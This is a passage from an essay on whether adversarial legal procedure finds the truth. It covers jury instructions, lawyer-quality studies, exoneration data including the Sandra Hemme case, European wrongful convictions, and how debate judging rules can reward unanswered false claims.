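Jurors sometimes hear inadmissible evidence before the judge can exclude it. For example, a witness mentions the defendant's earlier conviction, the defence objects, and the judge tells jurors to disregard it. If they can't, the exclusion rule fails whenever they hear such evidence, and a lawyer may gain from letting them hear it.

In 2006 Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies of instructions to ignore inadmissible evidence and found that the instructions did not reliably remove the evidence's effect on verdicts. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible. The story model suggests that complying is hard because jurors have already used the evidence to build a story they believe. If an earlier conviction helped a juror understand why the defendant went to the scene, the juror may still believe that story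 after the judge strikes out the conviction. This explanation also fits Kassin's finding that an improper question could discredit an expert even after the judge upheld an objection.

Whether jurors disregard inadmissible evidence also depends on why it was excluded. In a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers, mock jurors read about a murder trial in which a secret recording had caught the defendant confessing. They largely ignored the recording when told it was inadmissible because it was hard to make out, but it still influenced those told it was inadmissible because the police had obtained it illegally. These jurors were trying to reach the right verdict, and an illegally obtained recording can still be accurate.

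Jurors who disobey an instruction to ignore evidence may therefore reach more accurate verdicts when the law excludes reliable evidence to protect a right such as privacy. Their disobedience weakens that right, because the police gain from an unlawful search if jurors still consider the evidence. The result is worse when a rule excludes evidence that jurors are likely to overvalue, such as an earlier conviction. Jurors may see no reason to obey because they think the evidence is reliable and relevant, but the rule exists because they judge its importance poorly.

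Replacing the jury with a judge would not remove the problem. In 2005 Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski reported experiments in which judges ignored a confession that the police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer, but could not fully ignore other inadmissible information, such as a private conversation between a lawyer and a client. A judge who sits alone usually has to look at disputed evidence to rule on it. In a jury trial, the judge can rule on the evidence beforehand, so the jurors may never hear it.

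## Effects of unequal lawyers and resources

Opposed advocates can correct each other's errors only if both are reasonably good. If one lawyer has found the weak point in the opposing evidence and the other has barely read the file, the court hears corrections from only one of them. Pennington and Hastie's experiment included a mild version of this problem, in which only one side presented its evidence in story order.

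### A model of unequal skill

Suppose that being right adds 0.4 to a side's log-odds of winning (the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing), and that having the more skilled advocate also adds to them. If the advocates are equally skilled, the side that is right has log-odds of 0.4 and wins 60 per cent of the time.

Real lawyers, unlike two copies of the same AI system, are rarely equal. As an illustration, suppose that being right adds 0.4 to a side's log-odds of winning and having the better advocate adds 2. The side that is right then wins 92 per cent of the time if it has the better advocate (log-odds of 2.4) and only 17 per cent if it has the worse one (log-odds of −1.6). If chance decides who gets the better advocate, the side that is right wins 54 per cent of the time on average, while the side with the better advocate wins 87 per cent. Nobody has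 measured either effect in real trials.

| Skill gap | Right side wins with the better advocate | Right side wins with the worse advocate | Average if chance assigns the advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 58% |
| 2 | 92% | 17% | 54% |
| 3 | 97% | 7% | 52% |

Inequality can help if better lawyers tend to end up on the right side. With a gap of 2, unequal advocates produce more correct verdicts than equal ones when the right side has the better lawyer in more than about 58 per cent of cases. This might happen where lawyers are paid only if they win, and so look for strong claims. If wrongdoers were usually richer than the people they harmed, the better lawyers would tend to be on the wrong side.

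The model also treats skill only as persuasion. A skilled lawyer may instead find documents and expose mistakes, which would increase the 0.4. If two well-prepared lawyers raised it to 1, the right side would win 73 per cent of the time. With two equally unprepared lawyers, the right side would win only 60 per cent of the time. Its chances therefore depend on how well prepared the lawyers are, as well as on whether they are equal.

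### When chance picks the lawyer

Court records don't normally show how much a lawyer matters, because good lawyers may attract strong cases and rich clients. In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) studied the public defender's office in Las Vegas, which represents people too poor to hire a lawyer and matched cases to lawyers by chance. The office assigned its lawyers to court dates months ahead, before anyone knew which cases would fall on those dates, and each lawyer normally kept the case to the end. The study covers 76 lawyers and 11,866 felony cases opened between 2003 and 2005.

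Defendants whose lawyer ranked at the 90th percentile were 14 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those whose lawyer ranked at the 10th, in an office where 39 percent of defendants served time. Luck probably explains part of this gap, though Abrams and Yoon's tests rule it out as the whole explanation. The lawyers averaged about 156 cases each, few enough that chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points between equally good lawyers. If the 14-point gap was calculated from the lawyers' raw records, the real gap is probably nearer 10, because independent sources of variation combine by their squares (14² is close to 10² + 10²).

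The article gives two conflicting figures for the same comparison of sentence length, 1.2 months in its introduction and 5.8 months in its results. The 1.2-month figure may be an error, because it matches the article's estimate for ten extra years of experience as a lawyer. Those ten years of experience shortened the average sentence by 17 per cent, while the rank of the lawyer's law school made no significant difference.

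Far fewer than 5 per cent of these cases went to trial, so the lawyers affected outcomes mostly through negotiations with prosecutors, where no jury heard the two sides. For example, fewer clients of more experienced lawyers pleaded guilty to the original charge instead of a reduced one.

*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) examined the cases of 3,157 murder defendants charged in Philadelphia between 1994 and 2005. Starting in April 1993, a court clerk sent every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, and judges appointed private lawyers for the others.

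Many defendants changed lawyers, sometimes because the public defender's office had already represented a witness in the case. At the formal reading of the charges, 59 per cent of those first assigned to a public defender had one, as did about 16 per cent of the others. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would reintroduce selection bias, so Anderson and Heaton compared the groups that the rotation had created. Of those first assigned to a public defender, 19.5 per cent received life sentences, against 26.2 per cent of the others. Dividing this 6.7-point gap by the 44-point difference in how many had a public defender gives the effect of having one, a reduction of about 15 points. After adjustment for the charges and the defendants' records, the reduction was 16 points, or 62 per cent.

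With the same adjustments, public defenders reduced expected time in prison by 24 per cent and murder convictions by 19 per cent. The evidence on convictions is weaker, because the unadjusted reduction is less than half as large and could be due to chance. The adjusted reduction is also not statistically significant after Anderson and Heaton's correction for testing many outcomes. About 80 per cent of defendants in each group were convicted of at least one charge.

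Public defenders' clients were also 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty than appointed lawyers' clients. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the public defenders persuaded clients to plead guilty to lesser charges to avoid the most severe sentences. Pay may explain why appointed lawyers did this less often. Appointed lawyers received a flat $1,333 for a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. They therefore earned more from a trial than from a plea, and nothing for extra preparation. The public defenders were salaried and worked in pairs with investigators.

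Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compares people charged in the same case in San Francisco. Because co-defendants' interests may conflict, the public defender's office there usually represents only one of them, and the court appoints private lawyers for the others. The office's lawyer has about an hour to choose. The head of the office said it tried to take whoever was in the most trouble, while the local bar association thought it might be picking the easiest cases. The records support neither account, since the defendants the office took had similar charges and criminal histories to those it didn't.

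Among 7,164 defendants, having a public defender reduced the chance of conviction by 6.4 per cent and the chance of prison by 22 per cent, and shortened prison terms by about 10 per cent. The effect on prison terms was smaller than in Philadelphia, perhaps because California's guidelines call for similar pay for both kinds of lawyer, or because most of the crimes were less serious.

The San Francisco public defenders did better than the appointed lawyers despite having a median of 6 years' experience, compared with 22. Their clients also changed lawyers more than twice as often. The American Bar Association strongly favours giving a defendant one lawyer throughout, as Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025) explain in *Assembly-Line Public Defense*. Shem-Tov's results suggest that a well-run office can make up for changes of lawyer, but they don't show whether its clients would have done even better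 with one lawyer. There are still few measurements of individual lawyers, but Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) have added estimates from another setting where cases appear to have been assigned at random.

### Offers of a lawyer in civil cases

People in American civil cases have no general right to a free lawyer, so researchers can compare people with and without lawyers. Legal-aid offices often have more applicants than they can help, and choosing among them by lottery creates a randomized experiment.

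Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, recruited tenants as they queued at Manhattan's housing court in 1993 and 1994 to answer claims for unpaid rent. At the time, an estimated 98 per cent of landlords in the city's housing court had lawyers, compared with 12 per cent of tenants. The researchers used numbered envelopes to assign 134 tenants to a group due to get a volunteer lawyer and sent another 134 back to the queue. Judgments went against about 32 per cent of the first group and 52 per cent of the second.

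Only 56 per cent of the first group got a lawyer, because the programme was inconsistent in serving tenants it had first assigned to lesser help. In the second group, 4 per cent found their own. Seron and colleagues estimate, after adjustment, that judgments went against 22 per cent of tenants with a lawyer and 51 per cent of those without. Anderson and Heaton's scaling method would give a gap of about 38 points instead of 29. Because the estimate depends on the method, the 20-point difference between the original groups is the safest figure. Most of the volunteers came from corporate firms and were new to housing law, and the judges had a reputation for helping tenants who had no lawyer, both of which should have made the effect smaller. But the programme's staff had also looked for tenants whom a lawyer could help, which could have made it larger.

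An offer of legal help made little difference for another group, people in Massachusetts with disputed claims for unemployment benefits. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reports a trial in which Harvard law students offered to represent some of 207 claimants, chosen by lottery. Of those offered help, 76 per cent won, against 72 per cent of the rest, and the offer delayed decisions by about two weeks. The data are compatible with anything from a 6-point fall in the win rate to a 16-point rise. Around 39 per cent of the people without an offer found help elsewhere, so the trial compared a group that had more help with one that had less.

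Greiner and Pattanayak don't blame the students, whose work was well respected. They suggest that people who phoned for help may have been unusually capable, that the legal questions may have been simple, or that the officials who ran the hearings may have helped people without lawyers. They also suggest that in some systems an official who actively questions witnesses for an unrepresented person may become passive when a lawyer appears. The lawyer would then replace the official's inquisitorial questioning instead of adding to it, and a small effect from having a lawyer would suggest that the official had been doing the job well.

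Two later trials of legal help for Massachusetts tenants, compared in Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy's *Randomized Evaluation*, fit this explanation. Both tested an offer of full representation against limited help, such as assistance with paperwork. According to J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, limited help takes less of a lawyer's time, so an office can help more people. In a district court, about two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In a housing court, the offer of full representation made no significant difference.

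The district court programme sought out and screened its tenants, and its lawyers were aggressive. In the housing court, a specialist employed by the court met the parties on the day of the hearing and investigated the dispute. The specialist also predicted the result and pressed the parties to settle, so a lawyer may have had little to add.

New York later began offering free lawyers to tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* uses the programme's gradual introduction to estimate its effects. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to face an eviction warrant or a judgment giving the landlord possession, and the courts ordered them to pay less. However, Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a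 month within two years. Landlords may raise rents because evictions have become slower and more expensive, whether or not the evictions lawyers prevented would have been mistakes.

### Repeat litigants and private wealth

Even if both sides had equally good lawyers at a hearing, other inequalities would remain. In a 1974 article, the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", such as a tenant who goes to court once, from "repeat players", such as a large landlord or an insurer. Repeat players learn what evidence a court wants and can draft contracts, such as leases, with future disputes in mind. They also employ specialists and get to know the court's staff.

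Repeat players can also accept a loss in one case to gain over many. A landlord facing a tenant with a strong legal argument can pay that tenant to settle, so that no court rules on the argument, and then go to trial against tenants with weaker ones. Over time, the precedents come to favour landlords even if every trial was fair. For these reasons, Galanter expected repeat players to come out ahead in general, even before impartial judges.

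Win rates alone can't test this argument, because an insurer that wins 80 per cent of its trials may have an advantage in court or may have paid the claims it expected to lose. Going to court often can also make a litigant more honest, since someone who will face the same judges next month loses more by being caught in a lie. In the models that penalise lying, a higher penalty helps the court.

Money also limits the search for evidence, as in Demougin and Deffains's model of a criminal court. A defendant facing ten years in prison would willingly pay £5,000 to trace a witness but may not have the money. How hard each side searches therefore depends on its wealth as well as on how much it has to lose.

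The burden of proof can make up for some of this. In the simplified example based on Shin's question, the claimant is the better-informed side. If the defendant could not afford to search for evidence, a court that ruled against a silent claimant would still be right 90 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of a court that tossed a coin when neither side produced evidence would fall from 80 to 70 per cent. But this protection depends on nobody being able to prove a false claim. If a prosecutor can call a sincere but mistaken eyewitness, an innocent defendant may need an investigator to find out why the identification was wrong.

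### Which way the better lawyer moves the verdict

None of the lawyer studies checked whether the verdicts were correct. They show that outcomes depend on advocacy, but not whether better lawyers move verdicts towards the truth or away from it.

In a hypothetical group of 100 murder defendants, 50 committed murder. With appointed lawyers, the court convicts 56 of murder, roughly the Philadelphia rate. It convicts 45 of the murderers and 11 people who are not murderers, so it makes 16 errors, counting the 5 murderers who escape conviction. With public defenders, the court convicts 11 fewer people, or 45. The number of errors falls to 5 if those 11 are not murderers and rises to 27 if they are, though the conviction rate is the same in both cases.

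The studies imply that some results are wrong. If the same defendant would be convicted of murder with one lawyer and not with another, one of those outcomes must be a mistake. An 11-point effect therefore means at least 11 errors per 100 defendants, counting errors under both kinds of lawyer, but it does not show how many occur under each. This assumes that each murder charge has a right answer, although a plea to a lesser charge is partly a compromise. Anderson and Heaton call the lawyer's effect "noise" because guilt should depend on what the defendant did. But a well-prepared lawyer may be preventing errors that an unprepared one would miss. Errors in sentencing are even harder to identify, since no fact about the crime makes twelve years correct and ten years wrong.

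Seron and colleagues write that lawyers improved tenants' results "independent of the merits of the case", but the lottery supports a narrower claim. It gave the two groups equally good cases on average, so the merits cannot explain the difference in their results. The lawyers might still have helped only the tenants with good defences. According to the programme's staff, the lawyers established how much rent a tenant really owed and won reductions where the landlord had neglected repairs, which makes a judgment more accurate. They also negotiated extra time to pay, which helps the tenant without correcting any fact.

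Greiner and Pattanayak suggest using the results people get with competent lawyers as a stand-in for the right results. If only one side has a lawyer, this measure counts that side's wins as correct even when the other side deserved to win. They also mention a version with lawyers on both sides, which is better but still assumes that equal advocates find the truth, whereas in the skill model they produce the wrong verdict four times in ten.

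A more informative experiment would test whether lawyers help deserving clients more than undeserving ones. Researchers could choose disputes that a reliable record can settle, such as whether a payment reached the landlord's bank account, and keep that record from the court until after the verdict. In the skill model, replacing a lawyer equal to the opponent's with one who is better by 2 raises the chance of winning from 60 to 92 per cent for a client in the right, and from 40 to 83 per cent, a larger gain, for a client in the wrong. If good lawyers mainly bring out facts, deserving clients should gain more, and undeserving ones might gain nothing.

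Where no such record exists, independent experts could rate each case before the lottery, using both sides' documents. Greiner and Pattanayak's students rated each claim's strength from 1 to 5 before the lottery, but only after interviewing the claimant. Their 207 cases are also too few to compare strong claims with weak ones reliably. Exoneration cases often involve inadequate defence, but they provide answers only for people whom a court has already convicted.

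Researchers could use Damaska's filmed crime to vary the lawyers on both sides. Different fact-finders would hear the same case argued by two strong lawyers, two weak ones, or one of each, with the strong lawyer in the unequal pairs working for each side equally often. Comparing the strong pairs with the weak ones would measure how much skill adds to accuracy. The unequal pairs would show how much of that gain disappears when only one side has a strong lawyer.

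## What wrongful convictions show about adversarial trials

An exoneration is an official decision that clears a convicted person because of new evidence, sometimes years after the verdict. The National Registry of Exonerations, run by three American universities, lists a case when a court, prosecutor or governor has lifted every legal consequence of the conviction. It held 3,797 American exonerations since 1989 when *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) compared it with registries for England and Wales and the Netherlands. Toglia and colleagues caution that relief from a conviction doesn't always prove innocence, so the list may include a few guilty people.

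### Which errors come to light

Exonerations are a biased sample of courts' mistakes, because someone must have both a reason and the evidence to reopen the case. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) reports that death sentences are less than 0.1 per cent of American prison sentences but accounted for about 12 per cent of exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. People facing execution nearly always have a lawyer, and courts review their cases repeatedly, attention that someone serving two years for burglary usually doesn't get.

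Specialists at innocence organisations and in units that prosecutors have set up to re-examine old convictions do much of the searching. According to the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), they helped to win 93 of the 147 exonerations then known for 2024.

DNA can clear a prisoner only if the culprit left biological traces and somebody kept them. It played a part in 17 per cent of the American exonerations. It is less likely to help when no crime occurred, as when investigators mistake an accident for a murder. The registry's latest annual report, quoted in the Charles Smith Blog's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026), lists 31 no-crime cases among the 97 exonerations known so far for 2025.

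Ignoring this bias leads to absurdly low estimates. In 2006 the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027 per cent. The figure came from dividing the known exonerations, nearly all for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, including those for car theft and tax evasion. This means counting every conviction that nobody has re-examined as correct.

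### How often courts convict innocent people

Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because the search for errors is most thorough in capital cases. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them, or 1.6 per cent, were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That percentage understates the error rate. Many of the others had been on death row for only a year or two, while exonerations took about ten years on average. Another 36 per cent had left death row but stayed in prison, mostly for life, and few people kept investigating their cases. Prisoners no longer under threat of execution were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of those still under threat.

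Survival analysis, a method common in medical research, can correct for both problems. It calculates the share of people still under threat of execution who are exonerated in each period, then combines the shares. Suppose that courts sentence 1,000 people to death and exonerate 20 of them in the first ten years. Another 480 then move to ordinary prisons, where nobody examines their cases. Of the 500 who remain on death row, 10 are exonerated in the next ten years. The raw rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3 per cent. But people still on death row had a 2 per cent chance of exoneration in each decade, so someone who stayed for both decades had a chance of almost 4 per cent.

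With the real data, Gross and colleagues estimate that at least 4.1 per cent of the 7,482 people, or about 307, would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution indefinitely. Courts and officials cleared only 117. The method assumes that those who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. If courts tended to spare people whose guilt seemed doubtful, the true rate of innocence is higher. It is also higher if some innocent people can't prove their innocence even with years of legal help. Any guilty people among the exonerated would lower it. Gross and colleagues consider 4.1 per cent conservative.

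It applies only to people sentenced to death. National Geographic notes that fewer than half of those convicted of capital murder receive a death sentence, and that jurors with lingering doubts tend to choose life imprisonment. Innocent people may therefore be more common among those serving life for murder, whose cases get less attention.

Researchers at the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, used new DNA tests of old physical evidence from murder and sexual assault convictions in Virginia between 1973 and 1987, without waiting for someone to take up a case. The first report covered 634 cases, and the tests supported exonerating at least 38 people, according to Davis Vanguard's *New Study Places Wrongful Conviction Rate at 5% for Murders*. A later report, *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions* (Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues, 2017), found that DNA supported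 a claim of wrongful conviction in 12.6 per cent of the cases where testing gave a profile of known origin. The corresponding estimate for all convictions with a sexual assault component was 11.6 per cent, according to Prison Legal News' *Study Finds Wrongful Convictions in 11.6 Percent of Sexual Assault Cases* (2018).

Such estimates depend on what one assumes about cases where the evidence is inconclusive, which made up two-thirds of the cases in the first study. Suppose that tests on 100 convictions are conclusive in 33 and point to innocence in 4 of those. The error rate is 4 per cent if every other conviction was right, but about 12 per cent if the inconclusive cases have the same error rate as the conclusive ones.

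The Virginia estimates also describe a period before courts could use DNA, when a rape victim often had to identify a stranger from memory. A DNA test would now settle many such cases before trial. Neither the Virginia studies nor the death row study measures errors in ordinary burglary, assault or drug cases. Spencer's model of jury verdicts covered a wider range of crimes and implied that about one convicted defendant in ten was innocent, but Spencer had no later evidence to check the verdicts against.

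### What the safeguards missed

The table uses Toglia and colleagues' counts of American exonerations since 1989. It gives the share of cases in which each factor contributed to the conviction, and the main safeguard that should have caught that factor. About 80 per cent of the cases involved more than one factor.

| Factor | Share of exonerations | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation or perjury | 65% | Cross-examination |
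| Official misconduct | 61% | The duty to disclose evidence to the defence |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 29% | Cross-examination and an opposing expert |
| Inadequate defence | 28% | Appeal |
| Mistaken identification | 27% | Cross-examination |
| False confession | 13% | A defence challenge to the confession |

Cross-examination can expose a liar only if the lawyer has something to ask about, and an honest but mistaken witness is even harder to expose. In 1998 a court in Minneapolis convicted Sherman Townsend of burglary after a local man said he was certain he had seen Townsend running from the house. The two later met in prison, where the man admitted that he was the burglar and had named Townsend to confuse the police. Levy (2026), in *Putting the spotlight on 'Official misconduct'*, quotes the registry's account of the case.

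The Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to give the defence important evidence that could help it. But the officials who hold the evidence also decide what to hand over, and a defence lawyer can't ask about a report that nobody has mentioned. Of the 97 exonerations in 2025, 70 involved official misconduct, and 55 involved a failure by officials to disclose evidence favourable to the defence. In a similar situation in Block and Parker's experiments, where only the party who deserved to lose knew the decisive fact, adversarial questioning did worse than inquisitorial questioning.

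Defence lawyers often failed to use the safeguards they had against flawed forensic evidence. In 2009 the law professor Brandon Garrett and the lawyer Peter Neufeld published a study of transcripts from 137 trials with forensic testimony, all of people whom DNA later cleared. Prosecution analysts gave scientifically invalid testimony in 82 of them. Defence lawyers rarely questioned the analysts about the invalid claims and rarely called experts of their own.

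False confessions are persuasive because they often include details that seem secret. In nearly all the false confession cases in Garrett's database of DNA exonerations, prosecutors argued that the confession included details only the culprit could have known, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice. But police can reveal such details to an innocent person through leading questions or photographs of the scene. Jurors may then treat the details as independent support for the confession, even though the details and the confession came from the same interview.

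Appeals corrected few of these errors. Toglia and colleagues report that 14 per cent of the first 200 people exonerated by DNA in the United States had won relief on appeal. American appeal courts mainly check whether the trial followed the rules, and they often cited "overwhelming" evidence of guilt when they upheld these convictions.

Registries of wrongful convictions can show how a safeguard fails, but not how often it works. If cross-examination exposed 90 out of 100 false accusers, the other 10 could still cause wrongful convictions, and the registries would not record the 90 successes.

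### Convictions without a contest

Some of these errors occurred despite a real contest, as when a jury believed a mistaken witness whom a competent lawyer had questioned thoroughly. Others occurred with hardly any contest. Gross and colleagues report that about 95 per cent of felony convictions in the United States come from negotiated guilty pleas, after routine hearings at which nobody presents evidence.

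An innocent person can have good reason to plead guilty. Suppose a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of losing at trial and would then get ten years. The expected sentence is three years, so an offer of one year looks attractive, especially to someone already in jail awaiting trial. In Houston, scores of people pleaded guilty to drug possession before laboratory tests showed that the substances were not illegal drugs.

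Defendants in England and Wales get smaller sentence reductions for pleading guilty, but 87 of the 420 wrongful convictions in the registry there also followed guilty pleas. Of these, 77 came from the Post Office scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted people running its branches for shortfalls that its faulty accounting software had produced. Many of them could not show what had gone wrong with the software, so a trial may have looked hopeless even though they were innocent.

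Withheld evidence and a defence lawyer who does not investigate can also leave a trial without much of a contest. A defender of Fuller could again ask for better-funded defence lawyers, and for stricter disclosure. A critic could reply that a system which relies on the parties to test the evidence is responsible when they don't. More money would help less in cases where both sides contested the case properly and the jury was still wrong, because even a well-paid lawyer has no reliable way to correct the memory of a sincere witness who has identified the wrong person.

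### The conviction of Sandra Hemme

Sandra Hemme spent 43 years in prison for a murder she did not commit. Her case involved both a lack of adversarial testing and adversarial testing that failed. The Circuit Court of Livingston County's *Memorandum, Order, and Judgment* (2024) describes the evidence. In November 1980 somebody killed Patricia Jeschke, a library secretary, in her flat in St. Joseph, Missouri. Hemme, who was 20, had left a psychiatric hospital earlier on the day of the killing. When detectives first questioned her about the murder, she was back in the hospital against her will, and staff had recently injected her with an antipsychotic drug and a powerful sedative.

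Hemme's story kept changing. She named a man called Joseph Wabski as the killer, and the police charged him, then discovered that he had been in a locked detoxification unit in Kansas at the time. After that, Hemme said she had killed Jeschke alone. During this period, a detective showed her photographs of the scene in which two cut pieces of television aerial wire were visible, and she first mentioned the wire two days later. She also described a white cat in Jeschke's flat, but Jeschke had a dog.

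In April 1981 Hemme pleaded guilty, so nobody tested this evidence. Her lawyer had not investigated her psychiatric history. The judge first refused the plea because her answers about what she had done were too vague. After a short recess she gave a fuller account, and the judge accepted the plea. An appeal court let her withdraw it in 1984 because her mental condition should have prompted an inquiry.

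Her trial in 1985 took one day. The prosecutor, Patrick Robb, later testified that only her own statements connected her to the murder. Robb told the jury that the statements contained details only the killer would know, and relied in particular on her explanation of the wire. The detective confirmed at the trial that he had shown her the photographs. The jurors convicted her even though they had heard how an innocent person could have known about the wire.

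But they had not heard about several reports from the FBI. In one, the FBI said that a palm print on the wire belonged to neither Hemme nor Jeschke, and asked for better prints from Michael Holman, a police officer who had used Jeschke's credit card the day after the murder. In another, the FBI reported finding many of Hemme's prints and none of Jeschke's on a magazine that Hemme said she had taken from the flat. Robb, who had never received these reports, told the jury that Hemme had thrown the magazine away. A rule requiring prosecutors to disclose evidence could not work if the police kept evidence from them too.

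Hemme's lawyer didn't use other evidence that was available. The prosecution's file contained records of Holman's questioning and of police work that contradicted his alibi, and the court found too little evidence that anyone had withheld either record. The jury also never heard that a man named Bobby Cummings had told the police he gave Hemme a lift that afternoon and left her miles from the city. According to Courthouse News, the judge found that the lawyer's failure to use the evidence against Holman had harmed Hemme's defence.

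That judge declared Hemme innocent in June 2024. The state's attorney general fought the ruling for months, and the case against Hemme did not end until December (KRCU, 2024). The police had destroyed the wire long before, so nobody could test it for DNA.

### Dutch and German errors

Inquisitorial courts convict innocent people too. Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers (2026), in *European exonerations*, analysed 144 cases from 20 European countries, including 33 from Germany and 15 from the Netherlands. Mistaken identification contributed to 24 per cent of the cases and faulty forensic evidence to 25 per cent, close to the American figures, but false confessions were much more common, at 35 per cent, and appeared in 7 of the 15 Dutch cases.

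Dutch procedure suggests one way a false confession can go undetected at trial. A prosecutor directs the investigation and compiles a dossier of police reports, witness statements and expert opinions. Judges rely heavily on this dossier and rarely question witnesses at the hearing. If the investigators settled on a suspect early, the dossier may contain little that points to anyone else, so even a judge who reads it carefully can reach the investigators' conclusion.

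In 2000 somebody killed a girl and wounded a boy in a park in the Dutch town of Schiedam. The police came to suspect the passer-by who had called them. He confessed under questioning and then withdrew the confession. Two courts convicted him even though the boy had described an attacker who looked different. Another man confessed in 2004, and DNA evidence supported his account.

A German court made a similar mistake about Rudolf Rupp, a Bavarian farmer who disappeared in 2001. Members of his household confessed to killing him, and some said they had fed his body to the dogs. They withdrew these confessions, but in 2005 the court convicted his wife, his two daughters and one daughter's boyfriend. In 2009 a recovery crew pulled his car from the Danube with his intact body inside.

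These cases fit Fuller's warning about officials who form a theory too early. But the police carry out the first investigation in adversarial systems too, so Hemme's case began in much the same way, with officers who kept returning to one suspect. The systems differ more in how the first theory is then challenged. An inquisitorial system relies on other officials to question it, while an adversarial system relies on the defence to build a rival theory, which a poor or badly represented defendant may be unable to do.

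### Why the counts cannot rank the systems

The American registry lists about 11 exonerations per million inhabitants, and the European one lists fewer than one per million for the Netherlands. This difference does not show that Dutch courts make fewer mistakes, because the European registry counts a case only if the conviction had become final. A Dutch defendant can first have a complete rehearing before three new judges, and an acquittal there does not count as an exoneration. A similar error in an American trial might survive an appeal limited to procedure and enter the American registry decades later.

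Errors are also easier to find in some countries than in others. American court records are often public, but the European researchers had to rely on sources such as newspapers, podcasts and published judgments. In the United Kingdom, courts quashed 260 of the convictions in the registry after referrals from an official commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice. Review bodies were involved in only 12 of the 144 cases in the European registry. That registry lists no exonerations from Belgium since 1970, although other researchers found 28 there between 1830 and 1963. It seems unlikely that Belgian courts have stopped convicting innocent people.

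A single discovery can also change the total number of known exonerations. More than 200 in the United States trace back to one Chicago police sergeant and his fellow officers, who planted drugs and weapons on people. Even the share of cases attributed to each cause is uncertain. The founders of the European registry specialise in false confessions, so they may have heard about more of them. Official misconduct was recorded as a factor in 17 per cent of the registry's cases and in none of the Dutch ones, but Schneider and colleagues think public sources often leave it out.

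Comparing single features of the two systems may be more informative than comparing totals. The Netherlands has no established guilty plea, so a Dutch court would have had to examine the evidence against Hemme in 1981 even though she had confessed. The judges might have noticed the cat, the dog and the changing stories. But they would have worked from a dossier, and if the police had left the FBI reports out of it, the judges would not have known to ask for them.

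## Whether winning a competitive debate tracks the truth

A trial lawyer's record depends partly on which cases the lawyer got. Debate tournaments reduce this problem because organisers assign each team a side and many rooms debate the same motion (the statement in dispute) at once. This should make tournaments a good place to study how opposed advocates affect a listener's verdict, but most of these verdicts cannot be checked against a correct answer.

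### How the rules award a win

In British Parliamentary debate, the main format at international university tournaments, two teams of two speakers support the motion and two teams oppose it. Each speaker has seven minutes. According to the judging manual of the World Universities Debating Championships, WUDC (2023), teams learn the motion and their side 15 minutes before they start, and may not consult a coach or go online. Some details may have changed, because that text was first compiled for the 2015 championships and WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and updated it for 2026.

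Judges rank the four teams by how persuasive they were. Under the manual, judges should imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter", who follows the news but has no specialist knowledge and no settled view on the motion. Judges with expertise must ignore it, and they may not supply a rebuttal that the speakers missed. A wildly implausible claim earns little credit even if nobody answers it, but other claims count unless an opponent rebuts them.

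In American policy debate, two teams argue over a topic that stays the same all season, so debaters can spend months researching it. Judging slides from the NFHS, a federation of American high school associations, tell judges "Don't debate the debaters". The *General Debate Judge Guide*, which covers policy debate and other American formats, goes further and says that an unanswered argument is "automatically considered true", even if the judge disagrees with it. The NCFCA, a Christian debate league, is less strict and tells judges that a team can sometimes safely ignore a minor argument.

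An example adapted from *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, by the debate coach Piotrowski (2026), shows how a false claim can win. The motion is that the government should ban very large data centres. The affirmative team claims, without evidence, that data centres use so much water that they will destroy the environment and drive humanity to extinction, and that extinction matters more than anything else. The negative team argues convincingly that a ban would eliminate jobs, but never mentions extinction.

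The judge doesn't believe the extinction claim, but under the American guide it counts as true because nobody answered it. The guide also tells judges to rely, where possible, on the debaters' own analysis of which arguments matter most. Only the affirmative has offered any, so the affirmative wins.

A British Parliamentary judge would give the extinction claim little weight, and the negative would probably win. But suppose the affirmative had said that one data centre uses as much water as a city of a million people, when the real figure is far lower. Many well-read people wouldn't know the claim was false. A water engineer on the panel would, but has to judge without using that knowledge, so the claim stands unless the negative challenges it. With 15 minutes to prepare and no internet, the negative may have no way to check the figure.

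### What balanced motions do to accuracy

The WUDC manual advises organisers to choose motions that are "equally winnable" for both sides. This makes the contest fair but limits how accurate the verdicts can be. Suppose 50 rooms debate a factual motion and each side wins in 25 of them. The correct answer is the same in every room, so whichever side is right, half of the verdicts are correct, which is no better than tossing a coin.

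Real motions are only roughly balanced. At the 2015 Australasian championships, supporters of a motion to block ransom payments for hostages won 14 debates and opponents won 8, according to Australs' *Motion Statistics*. That split could easily be due to chance. If the motion has a right answer, either 64 or 36 per cent of the verdicts were correct.

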